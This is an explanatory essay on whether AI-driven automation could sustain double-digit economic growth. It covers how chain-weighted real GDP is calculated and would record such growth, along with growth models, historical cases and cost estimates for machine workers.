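# Whether AI-driven automation could sustain double-digit economic growth, and what chain-weighted GDP would record

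## What double-digit growth means

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services an economy produces. Rich countries have grown by 2 or 3 percent a year for several generations. Some AI researchers and company leaders expect that machines able to do most human work will push growth to 10 percent a year or much higher, and many economists think they are wrong. The two groups disagree mainly about how fast machines could multiply and which kinds of work would hold back the rest. They also disagree about the measure of growth, real GDP, which can rise slowly while particular industries grow extremely fast.

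### What the statistics count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids counting the same thing twice. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2 and the baker sells the bread for $5, GDP rises by $5, not by the $8 of total sales. Adding up what each business contributed ($1, $1 and $3) gives the same answer, and so does adding up the wages and profits earned in the three businesses. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* divides the total by type of spending into household consumption, private investment, government purchases and exports minus imports. A new machine is a final good and enters GDP as investment, which matters for any argument about machines that build machines.

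Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it rises when prices rise even if output doesn't. Real GDP removes the price changes. In 1942 US output in current dollars grew by 28.8 percent, according to FRED's *Average of GDP and GDI, current dollars* (2026), which averages the spending count and the income count. (FRED is the database in which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes official series.) Real GDP grew by 18.9 percent that year, so prices must have risen by about 8 percent. Because the economy makes millions of products whose prices move in different directions, statisticians have to decide how much each one counts. The Bureau does this by chain-weighting, and the measurement dispute starts with that method.

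GDP per person is GDP divided by population, so total GDP growth is roughly growth in GDP per person plus population growth. If the US population grows 1 percent, for example, total GDP can grow 3 percent while GDP per person grows 2 percent.

Total factor productivity is output divided by the combined input of labour and capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Its growth is the part of output growth that more hours and equipment do not explain. In *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that it rose 0.8 percent in 2025 in private business outside farming, as output grew 2.6 percent and combined inputs grew 1.7 percent. It has risen by an average of 0.9 percent a year since 1987. Output per hour, the more familiar measure of productivity, grew faster over the same period, at 2.0 percent a year, because workers also had more equipment and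 more schooling.

Charles Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, writes the relation as

Y = TFP × K^α × H^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, H is labour adjusted for skill, and α is a number between zero and one. A common value for α is about one third. Doubling both capital and labour then doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26 percent, since 2 to the power of one third is 1.26. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it is the usual reason for thinking that a country cannot grow quickly for ever just by building more machines.

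### The arithmetic of growth rates

An economy growing at rate g is (1 + g)^t times its starting size after t years. It doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is very roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
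| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Growth rates that look small compound into large multiples, so the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Someone who expects output to double in that time, which would be remarkable, is forecasting growth of 4.7 percent a year.

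They add that growth would speed up gradually, so it would have to be faster in later years to reach the same level of output. An economy that grows at a constant rate needs 16.6 percent growth a year to become ten times larger in 15 years. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it must be nearly 25 percent a year for the remaining ten.

If income per person grew 30 percent a year, it would be about 1,000 times higher after 25 years, according to the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones above). The exact figure is nearer 700, because Jones rounds the doubling time down to 2.5 years. US income per person today is only about 100 times the level at which people starve, so even a 700-fold increase would be several times the rise over all of human history.

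### A higher level, a burst, and sustained growth

"AI will bring 10 percent growth" can mean several quite different things, and people who use the phrase often do not say which.

Suppose AI makes the economy 30 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been, with the gain spread over ten years and no further gains after that. Annual growth would rise from 2 percent to about 4.7 percent for the decade, then return to 2 percent. The gain would permanently raise the level of output, but it would raise the growth rate only for that decade.

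Now suppose there is a temporary burst, in which growth jumps to 10 percent for five years and then returns to 2 percent because some scarce input has run short. Growth is much faster than in the first case while the burst lasts, but after 30 years the economy is 2.6 times its present size, compared with 2.4 times in the first case. A year or two of very fast growth is therefore poor evidence of how large the economy will eventually become.

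Sustained double-digit growth means at least 10 percent a year for a decade or more. At 10 percent a year for the full 30 years, the economy would grow to about 17 times its present size. Unlike the other two cases, sustained double-digit growth requires a process in which each year's growth makes the next year's possible.

Explosive growth is faster still, but definitions vary. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines it as growth of more than 30 percent a year in the whole world economy. *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu, uses at least ten times the average rate of the past century, held for at least ten years. Taking the past rate as 2 percent per person, Clancy points out that a decade at 20 percent would produce about as much growth as 90 years at the past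 rate. Clancy read Besiroglu as arguing that partial automation could bring explosive growth for perhaps decades before tasks that only humans can do limited growth again. That growth would count as sustained under the ten-year test, even though it would eventually end.

### The long record

For most of history, output per person barely grew. According to the OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*, which summarises the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, world income per person rose about 50 percent between the years 1000 and 1820, or 0.05 percent a year. Population grew fourfold in the same period and absorbed most of the extra output. From 1820 to the end of the twentieth century, income per person rose more than eightfold and population more than fivefold. Bolt and van Zanden, economic historians who continue Maddison's work, estimate that world GDP per person rose from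 $1,174 in 1820 to $14,700 in 2016 (in 2011 dollars), or 1.3 percent a year. The fastest decade in their table is the 1960s, at about 3.1 percent a year.

The early figures are rough. Bolt and van Zanden place every region's 1820 estimate in the lower two of their four quality grades. But the evidence for the acceleration does not depend on them. Benjamin Jones, drawing on the economist Lant Pritchett, argues from the minimum income people need to survive. Charles Jones puts US income per person at around $3,000 in 1870. If it had grown at 2 percent a year for the two centuries before that, it would have started below $60 a year. The World Bank's extreme poverty line is about $700 a year, so earlier growth must have been much slower.

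The implications for future growth are less clear. Davidson observes that annual world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, would have some precedent. Benjamin Jones objects that these ratios depend almost entirely on which tiny number one picks for the distant past, since starting from zero would make the increase infinite. On his view, the past firmly establishes that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, but it has never risen by anything close to 30.

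Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 percent growth in the same way, because growth had only ever risen by 0.3 points, and would have been wrong. This seems a fair answer to anyone who rejects explosive growth out of hand. As Davidson concedes, it does no more than that, so the case for very fast growth has to rest on an account of what would cause it.

Charles Jones calculates that US GDP per person grew by 2.03 percent a year between 1870 and 2007. The rate was 1.76 percent before 1929 and 2.23 percent after. Within the later period, it was 2.50 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995. Electricity, industrial chemistry and the computer all arrived between 1870 and 2007, but Clancy remarks that it would be hard to pick out any of them on a chart of growth.

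Growth in total US real GDP, which includes population growth, has averaged 3.1 percent a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) gives 2.1 percent for 2025. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports 4.3 percent at an annual rate for the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. This means that output rose by about 1 percent over the three months, a pace that would give 4.3 percent over a full year. Investment in AI contributed a good deal of the growth, but the economist James Hamilton notes in the Econbrowser article that much of the money went on imported equipment. GDP counts only domestic production, so the net effect was more modest.

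### Countries that did grow at 10 percent

Some economies have already grown at double-digit rates. Besiroglu cites China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as a reason not to treat such growth as far-fetched. Japan is the clearest case in Bolt and van Zanden's tables. Its GDP per person rose from $6,354 in 1960 to $15,484 in 1970, or 9.3 percent a year. Because the population was also growing, total output grew by about 10 percent a year.

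In the same decade Japan's income per person rose from 35 percent of the US level to 65 percent. Its growth then slowed to 3.3 percent a year in the 1970s and 1.0 percent in the 1990s. China's income per person was a tenth of the US level in 2000 and grew by about 7.4 percent a year from then until 2010, according to the same tables, whose Chinese figures are lower than the official ones.

Economists call this catch-up growth. A poor country can install machines and copy methods that richer countries spent generations inventing, and it can move workers from farms to factories. Each of these sources of growth shrinks as the gap closes. Charles Jones cites Alwyn Young's well-known finding that total factor productivity grew surprisingly slowly in the East Asian "miracle" economies. Much of their growth came from adding inputs, and diminishing returns to capital mean that such growth cannot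 continue indefinitely. A country at the technological frontier already uses the best existing methods, so it has nobody to copy. In the standard growth models that Davidson reviews, its income per person can grow in the long run only as fast as its technology improves.

Japan's output per person grew at close to 10 percent a year for a decade, so it is hard to argue that construction, training and organisational friction make 10 percent growth physically impossible. But Japan's experience does not show whether new technology could arrive that fast, or whether diminishing returns would still set in if machines replaced the workers who become scarce.

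The US has grown faster than Japan did, but only in a burst, in the sense used above. Real GDP grew by 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943, according to the Bureau's annual figures in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025). Over those three years, output rose by 64 percent. Growth then fell to 8.0 percent in 1944, and output shrank by 1.0 percent in 1945 and by 11.6 percent in 1946. Output did not pass its 1944 level until 1951.

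From 1933 to 1943, US real GDP grew by an average of 10.3 percent a year, which meets the ten-year test on average, though not in every year. But 1933 was the bottom of the Great Depression, when output was 26 percent below its 1929 level, and 1943 was close to the height of war production. From 1929 to 1950, a period that includes both the slump and the war, growth averaged 3.5 percent a year. The rapid growth came first from putting idle people and factories back to work, then from the government buying weapons on a vast scale and drawing people into war work who would not otherwise have taken jobs. An economy can make these gains only once, and they don't raise the rate at which it can keep growing when fully employed.

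No country at the frontier has sustained double-digit growth except while recovering from a depression and entering a war, so the historical record is not enough to determine what automation would do. Whether output could sustain growth of 10 percent or more a year once machines do most of the work is a separate question from whether real GDP would show that growth. Computing is a reason to take the second question seriously. Benjamin Jones notes that the number of calculations a fixed amount of money buys has grown by more than 30 percent a year, while US economic growth has not accelerated.

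## How chain-weighted real GDP is calculated

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 apples and 50 haircuts in one year, and 1,100 apples and 52 haircuts in the next. Apple production has grown by 10 percent and haircuts by 4 percent, so growth in total output is somewhere in between. To get a single figure, statisticians have to decide how many apples a haircut is worth.

Statisticians use prices to add up different goods. If a haircut costs $30 and an apple costs $1, a customer who buys both could skip one haircut and buy 30 more apples, so the last haircut must be worth about 30 apples to that customer. At those prices, output in this example rises from $2,500 to $2,660, or 6.4 percent. If haircuts cost $40 by the second year and apples still cost $1, the same quantities give growth of 6.0 percent at the new prices. Both figures are valid.

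Nominal GDP is money that people actually spent, so in principle someone could add up the receipts. Jack Triplett, in a note accompanying Landefeld and Parker's *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts* (1995), explains that nobody could observe real GDP this way, even in principle. It is an index number, like the consumer price index, and its value depends partly on the formula used to calculate it.

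### Old prices, new prices and the Fisher index

The choice of prices matters much more when one good gets cheaper quickly. Take an economy that produces only computing and care:

| | Price, year 0 | Quantity, year 0 | Price, year 1 | Quantity, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $1.00 | 100 | $0.40 | 200 |
| Care | $1.00 | 900 | $1.02 | 909 |

Computing doubles, care grows by 1 percent, and total spending rises only from $1,000 to $1,007.18 because computing has become so cheap.

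The simplest way to measure real growth is fixed-base weighting, which means choosing one base year and valuing every year's output at that year's prices. With the earlier year as the base, the result is a Laspeyres quantity index:

L = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ = (200 × $1 + 909 × $1) / (100 × $1 + 900 × $1) = 1.109

Here p₀ and q₀ are the prices and quantities of year 0, p₁ and q₁ are those of year 1, and Σ means adding up over all goods. Growth is 10.9 percent. With the later year's prices, the result is a Paasche quantity index:

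P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ = (200 × $0.40 + 909 × $1.02) / (100 × $0.40 + 900 × $1.02) = 1.051

Growth is now 5.1 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from the 100 extra units of computing, which count for $100 at the old prices and $40 at the new ones.

Old prices usually give a higher growth figure. Buyers tend to switch to goods that have become relatively cheaper, so the goods that grow fastest are mostly those with the slowest price rises, and old prices give them too much weight. *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* (Landefeld and Parker, 1997) mentions an exception, the Korean War build-up, when government spending grew rapidly even though the things the government bought became relatively more expensive in later years.

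The Fisher index, which takes its name from the economist Irving Fisher, is the geometric mean of the two:

F = √(L × P) = √(1.109 × 1.051) = 1.080

By this measure the economy grew 8.0 percent. Triplett reasoned that each year's prices are equally valid, so it is sensible to average, and that economic theory favours the geometric mean. The Fisher index also divides the change in nominal GDP into a price part and a quantity part with nothing left over. In the example, the matching Fisher price index is 0.9328, a fall in prices of 6.7 percent, and 1.0798 × 0.9328 = 1.0072, which matches the 0.7 percent rise in total spending.

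A Fisher index compares only two years. Statisticians build a longer series by chaining, which means computing the index for each pair of adjacent years and multiplying the results together. *Estimating Methods* (2023), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gives the example of growth from 2014 to 2015, which uses only the prices of those two years. BEA does the same with adjacent quarters, then adjusts the quarterly figures to agree with the annual ones.

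Chaining makes more difference the longer prices keep moving. Let computing double again in year 2, to 400 units, while its price falls to $0.16, and let care rise to 918 units at $1.04. The four possible methods then give these growth rates:

| Method | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prices of year 0 | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Fixed prices of year 1 | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Fixed prices of year 2 | 2.7% | 4.2% |
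| Chained Fisher index | 8.0% | 6.5% |

With any fixed set of prices, growth speeds up even though computing and care each grow at about the same rate in both years. This happens because computing makes up a growing share of output when it is valued at prices people no longer pay. Chained growth slows slightly because computing's share of spending falls. The chained figure for year 1 stays at 8.0 percent whatever happens later, whereas the fixed-price figure changes each time statisticians choose a new base year.

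Other countries use similar methods. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) manual describes the Fisher index as the preferred measure and chained Laspeyres indexes as an acceptable alternative. According to Chevalier's *Chain Fisher Volume Index Methodology*, Canada adopted a Fisher index, chained quarterly, on 31 May 2001.

### Growth as a share-weighted average

There is a simpler way to think about chained growth, and most arguments about AI and GDP rely on it. Total spending is N = Σpᵢqᵢ, the sum over all goods of price times quantity. Each product pᵢqᵢ grows, over a short interval, at the growth rate of its price plus the growth rate of its quantity. Write sᵢ = pᵢqᵢ / N for the spending share of good i, the fraction of all spending that goes to it. Then

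growth of N = Σsᵢ × (growth of pᵢ) + Σsᵢ × (growth of qᵢ)

The first sum is inflation and the second is real growth. So if gᵢ is the growth rate of the quantity of good i, real growth is

g = Σsᵢgᵢ

Real GDP growth is the average of the growth rates of the quantities of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. For example, if a good accounts for 20 percent of consumer spending, a 1 percent increase in its quantity adds 0.2 percent to real consumption (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*).

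The formula is exact when prices and quantities change continuously and statisticians track them continuously. With yearly data, Trammell notes, they must choose first-year shares, second-year shares or something in between. The Laspeyres index uses first-year shares, which in the example were 10 percent for computing and 90 percent for care. This gives growth of 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 1% = 10.9%, as before. The Paasche index uses second-year shares, with a harmonic rather than an ordinary average. In the second year, computing's share had fallen to 7.9 percent.

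Averaging the two years' shares gives a rough estimate of Fisher growth, which is less accurate when prices and quantities change sharply. In the example, the estimate is 9.9 percent and the Fisher figure is 8.0 percent, because computing doubled in a single year. If computing had grown 20 percent while its price fell 15 percent, the estimate would have been 2.9 percent and the Fisher figure 2.8 percent.

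Suppose AI-driven industries accounted for 5 percent of spending and everything else grew at 2 percent a year. Under this rule, those industries would have to grow by about 160 percent a year to bring GDP growth to 10 percent. If they accounted for half of all spending, they would have to grow by only 18 percent. These shares change over time, and a good's share shrinks when its price falls faster than the quantity sold rises.

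### Deflators and quality adjustment

The example assumed that somebody had counted the units of computing and care, but for most goods nobody does. Surveys and tax records contain dollar amounts, so BEA usually calculates quantities by deflation, dividing the dollars spent on a category by a price index for that category, called the deflator. If spending on a product is $14 and its price index is 112, with the reference year at 100, the real quantity is $14 / 1.12 = $12.50 in reference-year dollars. BEA takes most of its deflators from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

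The price index must track the price of the same product from year to year, but products change. Quality adjustment corrects for these changes. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Need for Better Price Indices for Communications Investment* (2001) gives the example of a tire that costs twice as much and lasts twice as long. Its price hasn't really doubled, and an index that showed a doubling would make tire output look half as large as it should.

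BEA describes several ways to adjust prices for quality change. Statisticians can follow the price of the same model over time, which works well for standard products but badly when models change quickly. They can estimate what an added feature costs and subtract that amount from the price. Or they can use the hedonic method, which regresses prices on product characteristics, such as a computer's speed and memory, to estimate what this year's model would have cost last year. Erich Strassner and David Wasshausen of BEA date the first quality-adjusted computer price indexes in the US accounts to the mid-1980s, when BEA developed them with IBM.

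The official figures for computers have changed a lot since then. FRED's *Gross domestic purchases* (2026) puts the price index for computers bought in the United States at 95.3 in 2025, with 2017 as 100, a fall of about 0.6 percent a year. That is a far smaller change than the long-run rise of more than 30 percent a year in calculations per dollar that Benjamin Jones cites, though the two aren't directly comparable because the price index covers whole computers rather than raw calculation, and a much shorter period.

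The effect of a deflator error on measured real GDP growth again depends on the category's share of spending. If a category has 1 percent of spending and its index understates the annual price decline by 20 percentage points, measured growth is about 0.2 points too low. The same error in a category with 20 percent of spending would make measured growth about 4 points too low.

BEA revises these methods regularly. *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (BEA, 2026) describes changes planned for September 2026, including a new deflator for consumer software that combines the existing consumer price index with producer prices for games and for hosting services. BEA also plans to derive the quantity of portfolio management and investment advice services from the industry's employment statistics rather than by deflating spending. This may well be an improvement today,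 but unless BEA also adjusts for productivity, a firm that used AI to advise the same clients with half the staff would appear to have halved its output.

### Why the United States changed its method in 1996

Until 1996, BEA valued output at the prices of a fixed base year and moved the base forward about every five years. Economists had long known that this produced a bias, but it was small enough to ignore until BEA began adjusting computer prices for quality. Steindel (1995) calculated in *Chain-weighting*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York article, that the price of office and computing equipment fell by 11 percent a year from 1985 to 1995, while real spending on it rose by 20.9 percent a year. Moving the base year from 1982 to 1987, after computers had become much cheaper, cut measured GDP growth for 1982–88 by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year.

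By the late 1990s the problem was far worse. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, recalculated US growth in 1998 with several base years (NIPA stands for the national income and product accounts, from which GDP comes):

| Prices used | US real GDP growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Whelan used broader categories than BEA does, and this probably makes the figures too low. The chain-weighted figure was just under 4 percent.

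If computers are valued at 1970 prices, the United States had explosive growth in 1998, with output rising by a third. Very few people would say that Americans became that much richer that year. Computers like those households bought in 1998 would have been extremely expensive in 1970, and people would have bought far fewer of them. As Whelan remarks, the increase in computing would never have happened without the fall in prices, so it makes little sense to value it as though prices had not changed.

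Steindel shows the fault with a factory that can make either computers or widgets from the same materials and labour. Computers were more expensive than widgets in 1987, but by 1995 the two sold for the same price. If the owner switched from widgets to computers in 1995, the value of the factory's output at 1995 prices would not change, but real GDP in 1987 prices would rise.

The bias also grows with time. In *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, Charles Jones (2002) describes an economy where people always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges, while computer output grows 10 percent a year and orange output doesn't grow at all. At fixed prices, growth starts at 5 percent and rises towards 10, because computers make up a growing share of output. Chain-weighted growth stays at about 5 percent, because half of spending still goes on oranges.

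Fixed weights normally understate growth before the base year. Jones cites manufacturing output from 1977 to 1987, which grew 1.7 percent a year at 1987 prices and 2.7 percent with chain weights. Every rebasing therefore lowered recent growth and changed the record of earlier decades. The gap between Whelan's figures for 1990 and 1995 prices suggests that if the BEA had kept rebasing every five years, it would have had to revise growth in the late 1990s down by about two percentage points. According to Landefeld and Parker, much of the fall in output after the Second World War in the old series came from valuing weapons at modern prices, which were much higher than those of the 1940s.

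Steindel describes some forecasters' objections to the change. They argued that high technology was producing a growth spurt that the statistics ought to show, and that BEA was fixing a technical fault while ignoring a bigger one, the overstatement of inflation in individual industries. Steindel replied that simply moving the base year to 1992 would also have lowered recent growth, and that reporting higher growth was no reason to keep 1987 prices. This reply seems right about the weights, but it doesn't answer the objection about overstated inflation, because chain-weighting combines the existing deflators without correcting errors in them.

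### Why the parts no longer add up

BEA publishes real GDP in "chained 2017 dollars". It sets real GDP equal to nominal GDP in 2017 and applies the chained growth rates forwards and backwards from there. The choice of 2017 sets the scale and has no effect on growth rates. BEA does the same for consumption, investment and the other components separately, so the chained components generally don't add up to real GDP, although they would at fixed prices.

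In the example, with year 0 as the reference year, real GDP in year 1 is $1,080. Real computing is $200 and real care is $909, which add up to $1,109, or $29 more than real GDP. The difference arises because each component grows at its own rate while the total grows at an average that uses up-to-date prices, not because of an error in the data. BEA lists it in its tables as a "residual". According to the IMF manual, chained totals have this property whichever index formula a country uses.

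One consequence is that the ratio of one real series to another is not a share. In Jones's economy of computers and oranges, real computer output overtakes real GDP in the fifteenth year, although computers never take more than half of spending. The effect is milder in the US figures, where real investment in equipment and software rose from about 3 percent of real GDP in 1950 to nearly 12 percent in 2000, while its share of spending rose from about 6 to about 10 percent. The share of the economy spent on data centres or chips is nominal spending on them divided by nominal GDP.

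Subtracting a component from chain-weighted real GDP also gives misleading results. Real GDP grew 3.8 percent a year in 1996–98. Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output leaves a remainder that grew only 2.1 percent a year, which makes it look as if computers contributed 1.7 points of growth. The correct method is to recompute the index without computers. That index grew 3.2 percent a year, so computers contributed 0.6 points. Their output was growing 60 percent a year, so by the share-weighted rule they made up only about 1 percent of spending.

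There is an exact way to divide up chained growth. BEA calculates the contribution of each good as

(p₀ + p₁/D) × (q₁ − q₀) / Σ(p₀ + p₁/D)q₀

where D is the Fisher price index for the whole economy. This values each change in quantity at an average of the old price and the new price, after removing general inflation from the new one. In the example, computing contributes 7.0 points and care 0.9, and before rounding they sum exactly to the Fisher growth rate.

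Studies of capital can make the same mistake. A standard way to estimate the depreciation rate is to take last year's capital stock, add investment, subtract this year's stock and divide by last year's. Whelan found that, with chained US totals, this gives a rate that rises from 4.0 percent in 1960 to 8.3 percent in 1997. Averaging the rates for individual kinds of equipment and buildings, weighted by their shares of the stock's current value, gives a rise from 5.8 to 7.0 percent. Economists who used the first set of rates in a growth model would greatly overstate the increase in depreciation.

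## Why replacing workers with machines could speed up growth

An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. The case for very fast growth is that if machines could do the workers' jobs, investment could expand everything that production needs, and the diminishing returns that normally slow growth would weaken or disappear.

### Adding machines to a fixed workforce

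Suppose an economy has machines and buildings worth $300 and produces $100 a year. It invests 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year (depreciation). In the first year it invests $20 and loses $15, so capital grows by $5, or 1.7 percent. With α at one third and no change in technology or the workforce, output grows a third as fast, at 0.6 percent.

Growth then slows, because wear rises in step with capital while saving rises in step with output, which grows more slowly. When capital reaches $462, output is $115 and the economy saves $23 a year, just enough to replace what wears out, so growth stops. If the economy saved half of its output, growth would still stop, but later, with capital at $1,826, six times its starting value, and output at $183.

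After that, only better technology can raise output. Trammell and Korinek's review of the economic literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), explains that the technology has to make each worker more effective, because labour is the scarce input.

### When machines do all the work

Now suppose that machines can do every task that production needs, including building, running and repairing other machines. Economists call this full automation. A second set of identical factories, with its own machine workers, should produce the same output again, so doubling the capital doubles the output. That gives

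Y = A × K

where K now includes the machine workers and A is output per unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the economy saves a fraction s of its output and a fraction d of its capital wears out, capital changes each year by sAK − dK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − d

This is the AK model. Capital does not appear in the growth rate, so growth doesn't slow as machines pile up. With 5 percent depreciation:

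| Output per unit of capital | Growth, saving 20% | Growth, saving 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| 0.8 | 11.0% | 35.0% |

The top row is the economy of the earlier example, after full automation. Before automation, saving half of output took the economy to $183, where it stopped growing. Now the same saving rate makes it grow by 11.7 percent a year indefinitely. At a 20 percent saving rate, it grows by only 1.7 percent a year, which is slower than the United States grows today with human workers. Full automation removes the ceiling, but whether growth reaches double digits depends on how much a machine produces relative to its cost and on how much people invest.

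### What a machine worker would have to cost

Trammell and Korinek describe a model, inspired by the economist Robin Hanson, in which firms can spend money either on ordinary equipment or on robots that replace workers. When capital earns a third of income, building robots becomes worthwhile once a robot costs less than twice the capital per worker. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or $424,000 per worker, according to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Firms would therefore start building robots once one that fully replaced a worker cost less than about $850,000.

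At that price, robots would be cheap enough to replace workers but would do almost nothing for growth. If US output per unit of capital is about a third, a fully automated economy with $850,000 robots would have an A of only 0.11, and saving 20 percent of output would not replace the capital that wore out. Robots would have to cost about $160,000 for A to return to a third, and about $45,000 for it to reach 0.8.

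Erdil and Besiroglu, who were both at the research group Epoch AI, do a similar calculation for AI workers. Assuming no technological progress, they find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000, based on the price of computing and Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs around 10^15 operations a second. Their figure assumes software as efficient as the brain. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough, and rich countries have often saved that much.

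The result is sensitive to the inputs, as they acknowledge. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the high end of Carlsmith's range, matching it costs $150,000, and the economy would only just reach 30 percent growth by saving all its output. The calculation also ignores depreciation. If chips depreciate at 30 percent a year, which is about right for a three-year life, the economy would have to save 40 percent of output to grow that fast, even with the original inputs.

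The calculation also leaves out robot bodies. An industrial spot-welding robot costs about $100,000, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, and adding that to the $15,000 would raise the required saving rate to 83 percent. That rate may well fall, because they expect chip prices to halve every two and a half years and a robot that works around the clock can replace more than one person. But cheaper chips don't make motors and gearboxes cheaper, and leaving out robot bodies seems to me the weakest part of the calculation for physical work.

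### Whether people would invest enough

Few countries have saved half of their output, but full automation would make the incentive to save much stronger. Today, if a machine helps produce 33 cents of output a year for each dollar it cost, workers receive about 22 cents and the owner about 11, or about 6 after subtracting wear. If machines did all the work, the owner would receive all 33 cents, or 28 after wear.

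Economists usually assume people's consumption grows at a rate of (r − δ)/η, where r is the return on saving, δ is impatience and η measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. With a return of 28 percent, impatience of 2 percent and η of 2, consumption would grow by 13 percent a year, and people would save about 55 percent of output to achieve it. If η were 4, they would save 35 percent and growth would be under 7 percent. Both values of η are reasonable, so saving behaviour alone could decide whether growth reached double digits.

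Saving also depends on who owns the machines. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues showing that people who live mainly on capital income save more than people who live on wages, which would raise saving as income shifted to capital. They also cite economists who study the case in which retirees, who are keen to spend, own most of the capital.

The growth rate would also rise over time if technology kept improving the machines. In the slow case, where A is a third and the saving rate is 20 percent, growth would climb from 1.7 percent to 10 percent in 41 years if A rose by 2 percent a year, and in less than nine years if A rose by 10 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on improving machines once labour no longer holds output back. They also show that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people become ever less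 willing to postpone consumption as they grow richer.

### The knife-edge objection

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objects that the AK model's result depends on the fragile assumption that output is exactly proportional to capital. If the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. Hammond thinks forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from the assumed exponent.

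The exponent on capital is likely to be below 1 because nobody can manufacture land. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at under 5 percent. If that share stayed at exactly 5 percent, the exponent on capital would be 0.95, and long-run growth would equal TFP growth divided by 0.05. With TFP growing at its recent US rate of 0.9 percent a year, the economy would grow 18 percent a year, compared with 1.4 percent when a fixed workforce earns two thirds of income.

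The 18 percent figure describes the long run, which this model approaches very slowly. An automated economy that starts with A at a third and saves 20 percent of output would take more than a century to reach even 10 percent growth. One that starts with A at 0.8 and saves half of its output would grow at 34 percent at first and still at about 29 percent after 20 years. Hammond is right that diminishing returns set in, but with an exponent of 0.95 they do so too slowly to affect growth much within a generation, and the starting values of A and s matter far more.

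By then, though, the second economy would be several hundred times its original size. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could expand its built-up land roughly a hundredfold and its energy use a thousandfold before running out of habitable land and sunlight. Unless it used land much more efficiently, the economy would reach the land limit in about 15 years. The formula also assumes that the income share of natural resources stays at 5 percent. If land proved harder to replace than the formula assumes, its share would rise and growth would slow sooner. Hammond may therefore be right to doubt that 30 percent growth could last, because of these physical limits, whatever the exponent.

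Hammond also points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers keeps the value of an extra worker low. But Qatar adds workers faster than it adds equipment for them to use. An automated economy would add equipment and machine workers together, so Qatar is weak evidence of how it would grow.

Some economic historians think an economy has escaped the limits of a fixed input before. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses an estimate of British growth by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. From 1750 onwards, Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly, which should have made land scarcer and rents much higher. Rents stayed nearly flat, so production must have come to depend less on land, and the obvious reason is that coal and steam replaced fields and draught animals. Workers may now be in the position that land was in then. The parallel supports a rise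 in the growth rate but gives little indication of its size, since growth after the Industrial Revolution settled at a few percent a year. Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, which suggests that machines are not yet replacing workers in general.

### Automating research

Machines could also speed up growth by doing research. Economists commonly describe research with an equation like this:

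growth of TFP = constant × TFP^(−β) × R^λ

R is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β is positive if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With these parameters, doubling research effort eventually multiplies TFP by 2^(λ/β).

Ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Hammond quotes a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, who found that US research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. They estimate λ/β at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by only about 25 percent.

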